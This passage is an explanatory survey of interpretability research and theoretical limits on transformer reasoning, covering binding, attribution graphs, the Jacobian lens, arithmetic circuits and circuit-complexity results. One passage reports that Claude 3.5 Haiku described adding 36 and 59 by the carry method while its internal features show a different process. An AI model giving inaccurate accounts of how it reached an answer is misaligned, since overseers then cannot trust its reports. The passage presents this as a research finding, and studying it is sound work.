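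They began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. The most successful roles gave each letter's position from both ends, such as "second from the left and third from the right". With these roles, the networks still gave the right answer over 99 per cent of the time in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and network type, and 97.3 per cent of the time in the other. Accuracy was poor when every letter had the same role, which amounts to a plain sum of features. The plain sum worked reasonably well, however, in networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, because the original order is irrelevant to that task.

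The 21 positions fit better in every case than a set of 729 roles based on each letter's neighbours. The number of roles alone therefore doesn't explain the good fit, even though a flexible enough equation can fit almost anything.

For language models, the team first studied the activations at the full stop after a sentence or list, which can contain information about all the preceding text. They tested seven models with publicly available weights, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b. A separate network learned to reconstruct the text from these activations, and a single wrong word counted as a failure. It always reconstructed simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" correctly. Its accuracy was usually over 85 per cent for lists of three to five nouns and over 50 per cent for sentences with more varied grammar.

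The equation's output worked just as well for the simple sentences, with roles for subject, verb and object, and about as well for the lists. For the more varied sentences, roles based on word position did better than roles based on grammar, even when the separate network had to produce a grammatical analysis. The full stop therefore seems to store mainly word order.

A separate network may use information that the language model ignores, so the main experiment tested whether GPT-OSS itself could use the equation's output to perform tasks. It had to solve problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, choose the conclusion of a syllogism, predict the result of a short Python program, and rewrite sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. It answered without a chain of thought. Its normal accuracy was 76 per cent on syllogisms, 94 per cent on passives and over 96 per cent on the other four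 tasks.

For each task, the researchers replaced the activations at every token of the problem in all 25 layers, leaving only the fixed instructions and worked examples unchanged. With the best set of roles, average accuracy never fell by more than 2.4 percentage points. This set used task-specific roles, such as "adjective of the object" or "second letter of list x", and let each token carry information about all earlier tokens.

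### Moving a word to another role

If activations are sums of bound pairs, one can replace a pair by subtracting it and adding another. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted the equation's vector for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added its vector for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. They did this in every layer, at every token that should carry the information. GPT-OSS should then respond as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

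| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |

Across 31 kinds of edit, with 100 attempts at each, the average was 90.3 per cent. Some edits require a further change elsewhere in the sentence. For example, when a clause such as "who recommends the lawyer" moves from a singular noun to a plural one, its verb has to change to "recommend".

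Perhaps these edits only change a word's place in the line. To check, the researchers compared sentences such as these:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

Moving "popular" to the librarian shifts the word from fifth to eighth place in both sentences. The grammatical change differs, however, because the librarian is the object in one sentence and part of a phrase about the tutor in the other. If only word order mattered, the edit for either sentence would work on both. For sentences of this type, each edit always worked on its own sentence and never on the other. The contrast was weaker with relative clauses, where in the worst case the wrong edits worked 39 and 61 per cent of the time. GPT-OSS's representations therefore reflect grammar, but word order probably matters too in some constructions.

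Replacing one word with another worked almost as well when the researchers edited only the activations at that word, but moving a word to a new role worked much less well that way. A word's identity seems to be stored mostly at that word's own token, while information about structure seems to be spread over many tokens.

### Combinations left out of the fitting

The equation can fit well even without real binding. If its vectors have enough dimensions, fitting can in effect produce a separate vector for every pair, which would be "John as subject" again. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairs, such as C in third place, out of the fitting and then tested the equation on them. It can handle a new pair only if the network represents that pair in the same way as the others. They confirmed this with two networks whose structure they knew, one using real tensor products and the other a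 random vector for each pair. The equation fitted both networks on familiar pairs, but only the tensor-product network on new ones.

They also calculated how well one could do without binding. If $n$ elements are in unfamiliar positions, one can place all the others and guess the order of these $n$, with a 1 in $n!$ chance of being right. That is 1 in 2 for two elements and 1 in 24 for four. For nearly all the networks, the equation did much better than this when there were several new pairs. The exceptions were one type of letter network on the interleaving task, the earliest layer of some language models, and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. In the validation runs for arithmetic, accuracy with two new pairs was 43 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing their order.

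The success also depended on a penalty that discourages the equation from using many dimensions. For three of the language models, accuracy with five new pairs was zero without the penalty and 86 to 90 per cent with it. The penalty is a reasonable way to discourage the equation from using a separate vector for every pair, and the researchers set its strength using different pairs from those in the final test. But the need for it means that a good fit on familiar pairs does not guarantee a good fit on new ones.

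The pairs left out when fitting the equation were still in the network's training data. Networks often do badly on combinations that are new to them. In 2020 Kim and Linzen found that networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop shared structure only for combinations it was trained on. In that case its activations would have parts, but being able to represent "John loves Mary" would not guarantee that it could represent "Mary loves John", which is the guarantee Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about.

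### Approximation, implementation and rules

The equation can closely approximate a network's activations without describing how the network produces them. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing the structure of a feather without explaining how feathers grow, and they don't claim that networks compute tensor products. The equation may make distinctions that the network does not. For instance, if a network recorded only positions from the left, roles that give positions from both ends would still fit it perfectly. Several other binding schemes are special cases of the same equation, so the results support fillers and roles in general but not one particular scheme. The team also chose the roles by hand, for tasks that a simple symbolic program could do perfectly. The activations might be less orderly in ordinary conversation.

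The edits are stronger evidence than the fit because they test whether the bound pairs affect the model's answers. Fodor and Pylyshyn required that the physical counterparts of symbols, and of their arrangement, cause the system's behaviour. In GPT-OSS, replacing one bound pair with another changed the answer as predicted about nine times in ten.

Fodor and Pylyshyn could still call this a mere implementation of a symbol system. McCoy and colleagues disagree and defend Smolensky's limitivism, the view that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but in practice only approximate them. They point out that about one edit in ten failed, which should not happen in an exact symbol system. But a failed edit could also mean that the equation described the network slightly inaccurately.

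Their other evidence comes from the full stops. The separate network reconstructed 71 per cent of the more varied sentences from the activations in GPT-OSS's middle layer, but 96 per cent from the equation's output, even though it had been trained only on the real activations. They conclude that the activations contain an imperfect version of a symbolic structure and the equation a clean one. This is more convincing than the failed edits, but a defender of symbols could reply that the network still implements the structure, only noisily. McCoy and colleagues think the deviations may be useful, perhaps for combining strict structure with the graded, statistical side of language, but their experiments don't test this.

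Fodor and Pylyshyn required both structured representations and operations that depend on their form, such as the rule that infers P from any "P and Q". For the problem −2 + 3 × −4, the equation has terms for the numbers and signs in their positions, but no term for the product, −12. GPT-OSS has to work that out from the structured input as it writes its answer. The experiment doesn't show whether it applies a general rule, recalls a memorised result or does something in between.

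## Tracing the steps inside one pass of a language model

If GPT-OSS works out −2 + 3 × −4 step by step, its activations must represent the product −12 before they represent the answer, and the answer must depend on that product. Recalling a memorised answer would not require −12. Without a chain of thought, the multiplication step does not appear in the text, so researchers have to look for it inside the network.

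### Reading a result and replacing it

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues used probes in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) to find where Llama 3 8B computes the answer to problems such as "226 − 68 =". They trained a separate probe for each layer and each position in the text to pick the answer from 1,000 numbers. The probes were accurate only at the last position, and only from about halfway through the layers.

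A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it, and the probe may have supplied some of it. Suppose a probe identifies the state as Texas from the activations for "Dallas". If its training examples included other Texan cities, it may have learned which cities are in Texas. It would then need only the name of the city from the network.

Activation patching tests whether the network uses a particular part of itself to produce an answer. Nikankin and colleagues ran Llama on "226 − 68 =" but replaced one part's output with the output it had produced for "21 + 17 =". If this shifts probability from 158 towards 38, that part matters for the answer. The feed-forward layers had the largest effects. Only a few attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) mattered, and each copied information from one position to the final position.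 When the researchers kept only the important parts and set the rest to their average activations, the network retained 96 per cent of its performance on these problems.

Patching a whole layer replaces everything the layer has computed, so it shows where a calculation happens but not what it consists of. To show that a network uses "Texas" as an intermediate step, researchers have to replace only its representation of Texas.

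### A copy of the network with labelled parts

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a method for finding such steps without guessing them in advance. It uses a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the output of the feed-forward neurons from their input instead of copying activations. The transcoder can therefore take the neurons' place, giving a replacement model built from features that people can try to label. In this version, each feature takes its input at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. The team trained 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. About 235 of these features are active for an average token.

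The replacement is not very accurate on its own. For a smaller test model with 18 layers, it chose the same next token as the original about half the time, counting only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add back the error in the features' output, as researchers do with autoencoders, and fix attention at the pattern it has in the original model. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt, though it may not compute it in the same way.

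If attention is held fixed, each feature works much like the bird neuron, taking earlier features and the corrections as its inputs. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 towards a "Texas" feature, it adds 1 to that feature's total. An attribution graph diagrams these contributions, from the words of the prompt to the next token.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the features with the least influence on the output. This typically removes about nine in ten features and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explained. The researchers then label the remaining features, mainly by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

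The graphs still leave a lot out. For some unusual prompts, the unlabelled corrections account for nearly everything. The graphs also don't explain why attention moves information from one position and not another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "B" when asked to pick the year the Second World War ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865. The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depends on attention.

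Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, so they show that certain mechanisms exist but not how common those mechanisms are. According to the interpretability website Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended work with these graphs.

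### From Dallas to Austin

In one published case, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital. The model could have done the same, or it could have memorised the ending of a similar sentence.

The graph contains the two-step route. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming features then both favour "Austin". The graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model appears to use a shortcut alongside the two steps.

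Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the original model. They suppressed each group of features by setting their activations to a negative multiple of the usual values. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the capital-naming ones, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, the model continued with something other than a capital.

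The researchers then replaced the intermediate result. They identified the features for California using the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they activated these features in the Dallas sentence and suppressed the Texas features, the model answered "Sacramento". Features for places that are not US states could also change the answer, but the researchers had to activate them more strongly.

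The swap is better evidence than suppression because it has to produce one particular new answer, which the researchers can predict beforehand, whereas damage to many different parts of a network can spoil an answer. It is also better evidence than a probe because it tests whether the network uses the information. The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so if the model had relied entirely on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, replacing Texas with California should have made no difference.

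A sceptic could still object that the California features came from a sentence whose answer was Sacramento, so they may already have contained some of that answer. If so, activating them would insert the conclusion along with the premise.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a much larger study of intermediate results in newer Claude models. They used a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the model's tendency to produce a given token, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to get one direction in activation space for every token in the vocabulary. The lens uses these directions to produce a ranked list of words that the activations for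 a particular prompt would tend to make the model say.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else in the activations unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

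They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, each time replacing the intermediate result with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other cases don't necessarily involve a shortcut, because the lens finds these directions only approximately.

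To check whether the "ant" direction already contains "6", the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which the two swaps worked. If the animal swap worked only by inserting an answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. But the animal swap typically took effect earlier, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth. This is good evidence that the model first represents the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs.

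The study also shows that a probe can pick up much that the network hardly uses. For each intermediate result, the researchers calculated a direction as one might for a probe, from the average activations over prompts that implied the result in different ways. They split this direction into the part that a few lens directions could express and the remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers also held the lens part fixed.

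Even a direction that matters for one task may not matter for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages, for example in Spanish, and replaced the "Spanish" direction with "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. It also still detected an inserted French sentence. The lens showed "Spanish" in all of these tasks, so the lens alone would have suggested that the model used that direction every time. To continue the passage, the model must have relied on information about the language stored in some other form.

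### One result with several uses

A useful intermediate result should work in more than one calculation. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in questions about France's capital, language and continent, the same swap changed all three answers correctly. There would be no reason to expect this if the network had memorised a separate connection for each question. In this respect, the network is closer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's machine with the tape, which could use the same expression wherever it occurred.

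However, the swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or the lens directions for number words may not match how it represents them.

A single forward pass can also carry out three operations in the right order. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", which Opus 4.5 answers correctly, the lens ranks 21 at the top, then 42 in slightly later layers, and 49 only in the last layers. Patching experiments confirmed that each number affects the answer at about the depth where it appears in the lens.

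To find out what depends on these representations, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position. Doing this across a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from nearly perfect to almost zero, but hardly affected performance on sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. Performance on school math problems fell far more when the model had to answer immediately than when it could write out its steps. Because this method removes whichever directions are strongest, it shows less about any particular step than a swap does. The lens also misses concepts that don't correspond to a single token.

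### When two-step recall fails

Earlier models were less reliable at combining facts without writing out the steps. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They tested first whether the description of the singer made a model recall Stevie Wonder internally, and second whether stronger recall made it use what it knew about his mother. For some kinds of question, both happened in more than 80 per cent of prompts, but on average there was strong evidence only for the first step. Larger models were better at the first step but not clearly better at the second.

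*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) suggests a reason. Given "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", the models in the study identified John Lennon in the early layers and began to retrieve his spouse only in later ones. By then, the layers that could have supplied "Yoko Ono" may already have run. Each layer of a transformer runs only once per forward pass, whereas a computer program can use the same routine to look up both facts.

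To test this, they took activations from a later layer and inserted them into an earlier one, so that the layers in between could process them. In up to 66 per cent of the questions that a model had answered wrongly, at least one such patch produced the right answer. That figure is somewhat generous because it counts a question as fixed if any patch worked, but it shows that models often had both facts and failed to combine them.

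Familiar facts also make it hard to rule out shortcuts, since Stevie Wonder's mother and "Superstition" may appear in the same article. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2025) avoided this problem by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts learned separately unless they wrote out the steps, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew. Since no training text could have contained the combined answer, these successes are strong evidence that models can take two steps without writing them out. The failures with two invented facts mean that success on well-known facts doesn't guarantee success on newly learned ones.

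Models may also work out part of a solution before they write any of it. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1*, trained small models from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems with many interdependent quantities. Before a model wrote its first step, a probe could already identify which quantities the solution would need. Probe evidence alone doesn't show that the model uses this information, but the written solutions almost always left out the unnecessary quantities, which would be hard to do without using something like it. The probes also found dependencies between quantities that were irrelevant to the question, so the models had worked out more than they needed.

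### Adding 36 and 59

It is easier to see how graded classifiers could select a word, as in recalling a capital, than how they could give an exact sum. Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model estimates the sum and works out its last digit in parallel.

On the rough path, features for the approximate size of the two numbers activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates one for "the sum is near 92". On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 together activate a feature for this pair of digits, which activates one for "the sum ends in 5". Another path has intermediate precision.

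Made-up scores can show how an estimate of 92 helps produce exactly 95. Suppose the rough path gives 92 a score of 1 and subtracts 0.1 for each unit away from 92, down to 0. The last-digit path adds 1 to the score of every number ending in 5.

| Possible answer | Rough path | Last-digit path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 92 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 94 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 95 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
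| 105 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough path only has to be accurate enough to distinguish 95 from 85 and 105. Any estimate from 91 to 99 would still lead to 95.

The features for pairs of digits are necessary because a single neuron cannot detect sums of 5 directly. It would have to respond to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its total is a bias plus one contribution from each number, so its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it responds to both sums of 5, it must therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which is 5. Essentially the same argument shows that a single neuron cannot compute exclusive-or, and an extra layer solves both problems. A feature for "6 and 9" is a soft "and", and the feature for "ends in 5" combines several such pairs, including 7 and 8, with a soft "or".

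Ameisen and colleagues checked the two paths by suppressing parts of them. When they suppressed the feature for the final 6, the rest of the last-digit path weakened, while the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as if it had used 9 + 9 for the last digit. This interpretation doesn't always work, because suppressing the feature for the final 9 gave 91, whereas using 6 + 6 would have given 92.

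The model also uses the feature for "6 and 9" in texts with no addition sign. In one example from Lindsey and colleagues, a reference list cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, and the feature was active when the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 and 9", the prediction changed to 1998. A memorised answer to "36 + 59" would be little help in a bibliography, so the model has learned something more general about last digits.

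When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. But the graph for this longer conversation contained the same rough and last-digit features as before. In the school method, the tens depend on what is carried from the ones, whereas the model's estimate hardly changed when the researchers suppressed the last-digit path. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. Its explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it calculated the answer.

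### Partial rules or a clock

Nikankin and colleagues had already found a similar patchwork at the level of single neurons. They concluded that the four models they studied do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", rather than with a general algorithm or by memorising the answers. One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it favours 158 along with about thirty other numbers. A second neuron that favoured results ending in 8 would narrow these to 158, 168 and 178, and a third that favoured results below 165 would leave only 158.

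About 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, roughly 1.5 per cent of the total, were enough to give the right answers. For each important neuron, the researchers compared the problems that activated it most with the problems that fit various simple rules. They counted the neuron as following a rule if the overlap was above 60 per cent. By this standard, 91 per cent of the important neurons followed at least one rule. These neurons are fuzzy classifiers with recognisable classes, and none of them has to compute the answer.

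Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give what seems to be a very different account. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent each number $a$ by its position on a line and on several circles, using the values

$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10 \text{ and } 100.$$

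A line and a circle together make a helix. Each circle works like a clock face. On the circle with $T = 10$, the numbers 6, 16 and 36 have the same position, because a number's position there depends only on its last digit.

Adding two numbers on a clock face means adding their angles. With ten positions, each step is 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The sum is 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of 5. With a hundred positions, each step is 3.6 degrees, so the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their sum of 342 degrees is the position of 95. In principle, the larger face gives the whole answer, but a small error would matter because 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, compared with 36 degrees on the ten-position face.

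Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number, inserted activations for the correct number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The real activations raised it by 8.34 at the best layer, activations reconstructed from the helix by 7.21, and a general-purpose compression with the same number of dimensions by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not work, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. Later in the network, the activations at the equals sign closely match the helix for the sum.

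The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, because one is about neurons and the other mostly about the numbers they take as input. A ReLU neuron can compute one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules from one of the clock faces. For a number $n$, let its activation be

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(36^\circ \times (n-5)) - 0.9\big).$$

If $n$ ends in 5, the cosine is 1 and the activation is 0.1. If $n$ ends in 4 or 6, the cosine is only 0.81, and for other digits lower still, so the activation is 0. The neuron therefore picks out exactly the numbers ending in 5, although the clock face has no sharp boundaries. Ameisen and colleagues likewise see their rough and last-digit paths as essentially low- and high-precision versions of the clock method. They also found features that the clock description does not cover, such as one for sums starting with 9.

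Researchers still disagree about how the models get from the two numbers to their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that feed-forward layers combine the two helices into a third one for the sum, and that later layers read the answer from it. This would be a single procedure that applies to every pair of numbers. Nikankin and colleagues think the answer emerges from many separate rules that each cover only some problems. Finding a helix for the sum doesn't decide between these explanations, because if a model represents every number as a helix, separate rules that each favour the correct sum could also leave the sum's helix in the activations.

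GPT-J gets only 80.5 per cent of these sums right, but this doesn't settle the question either, because the errors could come from gaps in its rules or from an imprecise clock. Ameisen and colleagues' results for Claude 3.5 Haiku fall somewhere in between. They found partial rules, but these build on one another in a definite order, from digits to pairs of digits to properties of the sum. "The sum ends in 5" is therefore an intermediate result in the process sense, because it represents a fact about the problem and changing it changes the answer.

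## How many steps a fixed number of layers allows, and what written steps add

Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the last digit of a sum in several steps, each in a later layer than the one before. All the neurons in a layer work at the same time, so a layer can use only the results of earlier layers. A network's designers fix the number of layers, its depth, in advance (32 in a small version of Llama 3.1 and 80 in a larger one), but problems can require any number of steps.

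### Following a chain of pointers

Suppose eight numbered boxes each contain a slip of paper with the number of another box. Someone starts at box 1, reads the number on the slip, goes to that box, and repeats. Each step depends on the one before, so following $n$ slips takes $n$ steps. A network that followed one slip per layer would need $n$ layers.

A parallel method needs far fewer:

| Starting box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
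|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one slip | 4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| After two slips | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| After four slips | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The first row of results is just the slips. The second comes from using the first twice: box 1 leads to box 4, and box 4 leads to box 6. The third comes from using the second twice, since two slips lead from box 1 to box 6 and two more lead from box 6 to box 8. Attention can fill in a whole row at once, because every position can look up the position its number refers to and copy what it finds there. (This is more awkward in most language models, where attention only looks back in the text.)

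Each round doubles the number of slips covered, so ten rounds cover 1,024 slips and twenty cover more than a million. The method saves time by making more lookups. With 1,000 boxes, ten rounds take 10,000 lookups, most of them for boxes that turn out to be irrelevant.

The number of rounds still grows with the length of the chain, so a long enough chain needs more rounds than any fixed number of layers can perform. A better method might avoid this, but computer scientists have good reasons to doubt that one exists.

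### What fixed depth rules out

Their reasons come from the study of circuits made of simple gates. These circuits have "and", "or" and "not" gates, as well as majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. The class TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a number of layers that is the same for every input length $n$ and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. A majority gate is an "at least k" neuron, so these circuits are in effect shallow networks of McCulloch and Pitts's cells. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) argues that circuits are a better standard for measuring transformers than the grammars that theorists use to rank languages, because transformers also compute in parallel with a fixed depth.

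Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC$^0$. Their proof allows the precision of the network's numbers to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, which is enough to record a position in the text, since 20 bits can number a million tokens. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) shows that the same limit holds at precision far beyond what is practical.

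Many problems that call for step-by-step reasoning probably lie outside TC0. Deciding whether a contradiction follows from facts and rules such as "if A and B, then C" is outside TC0 if TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Deciding whether a series of one-way links leads from one point to another is outside TC0 if TC0 is smaller than the class NL. Following pointers is also outside TC0 under a similar assumption. Most specialists expect these assumptions to hold, but nobody has proved them.

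One limit holds without that assumption for networks with fixed precision, as on real hardware. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that these networks can solve only problems in AC0, the class that remains when majority gates are removed. Deciding whether most of the inputs are 1 is provably outside AC0. Rounding illustrates the difficulty. If a network stores only three significant digits, adding 1 to 1,000 gives 1,000 again, so a running count stops at 1,000.

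These theorems concern exact answers for inputs of every length, so a particular transformer may still handle all the lengths that occur in practice. They also apply only to a network that answers in a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their proof does not cover a model that can read its own earlier output.

### Shortcuts that networks learn

Some long processes have shortcuts that need only a fixed number of layers. Suppose a lamp is initially off, and at each of 100 moments someone may press a button that toggles it. To find whether the lamp ends up on, a network can count the presses and check whether the total is odd, instead of tracking the lamp through every moment. Attention can do the counting in one layer, and feed-forward neurons can do the check.

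*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies such processes in general. An automaton is always in one of a fixed set of states, and each input moves it from its current state to the next. The paper proves that transformers can simulate $T$ steps of any automaton with a depth that grows only with the logarithm of $T$. As with the boxes, they can combine the moves without first working out which state each one starts from. Many automata, including the lamp, need only a fixed depth. But no fixed depth is enough to keep track of five objects as they are repeatedly rearranged, unless TC0 equals a class called NC1, and whether it does is another open question.

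Transformers can learn such shortcuts through training. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best network got more than 99 per cent of the states right on new sequences. The networks couldn't have memorised the answers, since they were trained on at most a million of a vastly larger number of possible sequences. But training was unstable, and these results are the best of 20 attempts.

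The shortcuts were also fragile. Networks trained on the lamp problem made more mistakes on numbers of presses that were rare in training, and their accuracy fell sharply on longer sequences, as would be expected if they had learned to count and had separately learned which totals are odd. These problems did not occur in a recurrent network, which updates its state after each input, or in a transformer that Liu and colleagues trained to write down each state before moving to the next.

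A shortcut may still count as reasoning in the process sense, because the number of presses is a fact about the problem and the answer depends on it. But counting presses gives a different intermediate result from tracking the lamp's state, so a correct answer doesn't show that the network went through the steps in the question. This matters in practice because the two methods fail on different inputs.

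### Adding layers or repeating them

The limits above assume that depth stays the same as the input grows. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that looped transformers, which run the same block of layers repeatedly, can do more if the number of repetitions grows slowly, with the logarithm of the input's length. One set of weights can then simulate any given automaton on inputs of every length. Such a transformer can also decide whether a chain of links connects two points, using a version of the doubling method. A route of up to eight links exists if some point can be reached from the start in up to four links and the goal can be reached from that point in up to four more.

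An ordinary transformer can use the same methods up to a certain length. Simulating an automaton takes $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers for $n$ inputs (the brackets mean rounding up), which is 29 layers for 64 inputs and 77 for about 262,000. Finding links among 128 points takes 32 layers, but the construction also needs $128^3$ filler tokens, about two million, to store its intermediate results. A network of ordinary depth could therefore solve large problems in principle, though needing so many filler tokens makes this construction impractical.

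Merrill and Sabharwal also trained ordinary transformers to combine series of rearrangements of five objects. They measured the longest series on which the best network of each size was at least 95 per cent accurate. For layers 512 numbers wide, the formula they fitted to these results gives a longest series of about 23 rearrangements with 6 layers and about 310 with 24. Widening the layers helped much less. In the 6-layer networks, doubling the width added only about 7 rearrangements.

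Repeating layers adds sequential steps without adding weights, but the number of repetitions still limits what a network can compute. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that a circuit can simulate $r$ repetitions of a fixed block with depth at most proportional to $r$. Even with logarithmic depth, a network could not handle every set of "if A and B, then C" rules unless all problems in P had fast parallel solutions, which specialists doubt.

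### What written steps add

A chain of thought also provides sequential steps. A model following the slips can write down the number of each box it reaches. Each new forward pass then only has to read the latest number and look up one slip, so a few layers are enough for a long chain. The written token carries a result from the last layer back to the first. Within a single pass, a late result cannot reach an earlier layer, which is why models that identified John Lennon too late could fail to look up his spouse.

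How much this helps depends on how much a model writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out the following for an input of length $n$:

| Written steps | What they make possible |
|---|---|
| About $\log n$ | Little or nothing new |
| About $n$ | Simulating any automaton |
| About $n^2$ | Deciding whether one-way links connect two points |
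| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

The first row contrasts with the results on depth, where adding layers in proportion to $\log n$ was enough for the links. An extra layer updates every position in the text at once, whereas a written step adds only one token.

Similarly, Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with fixed precision and $T$ written steps can compute whatever a circuit of $T$ gates can. The model can write the value of one gate at a time, looking up the earlier values it needs for each. With about $n$ steps, such a model can track rearrangements of five objects, a task that is provably outside AC0. So for networks with fixed precision, the gain from writing does not depend on an unproved assumption.

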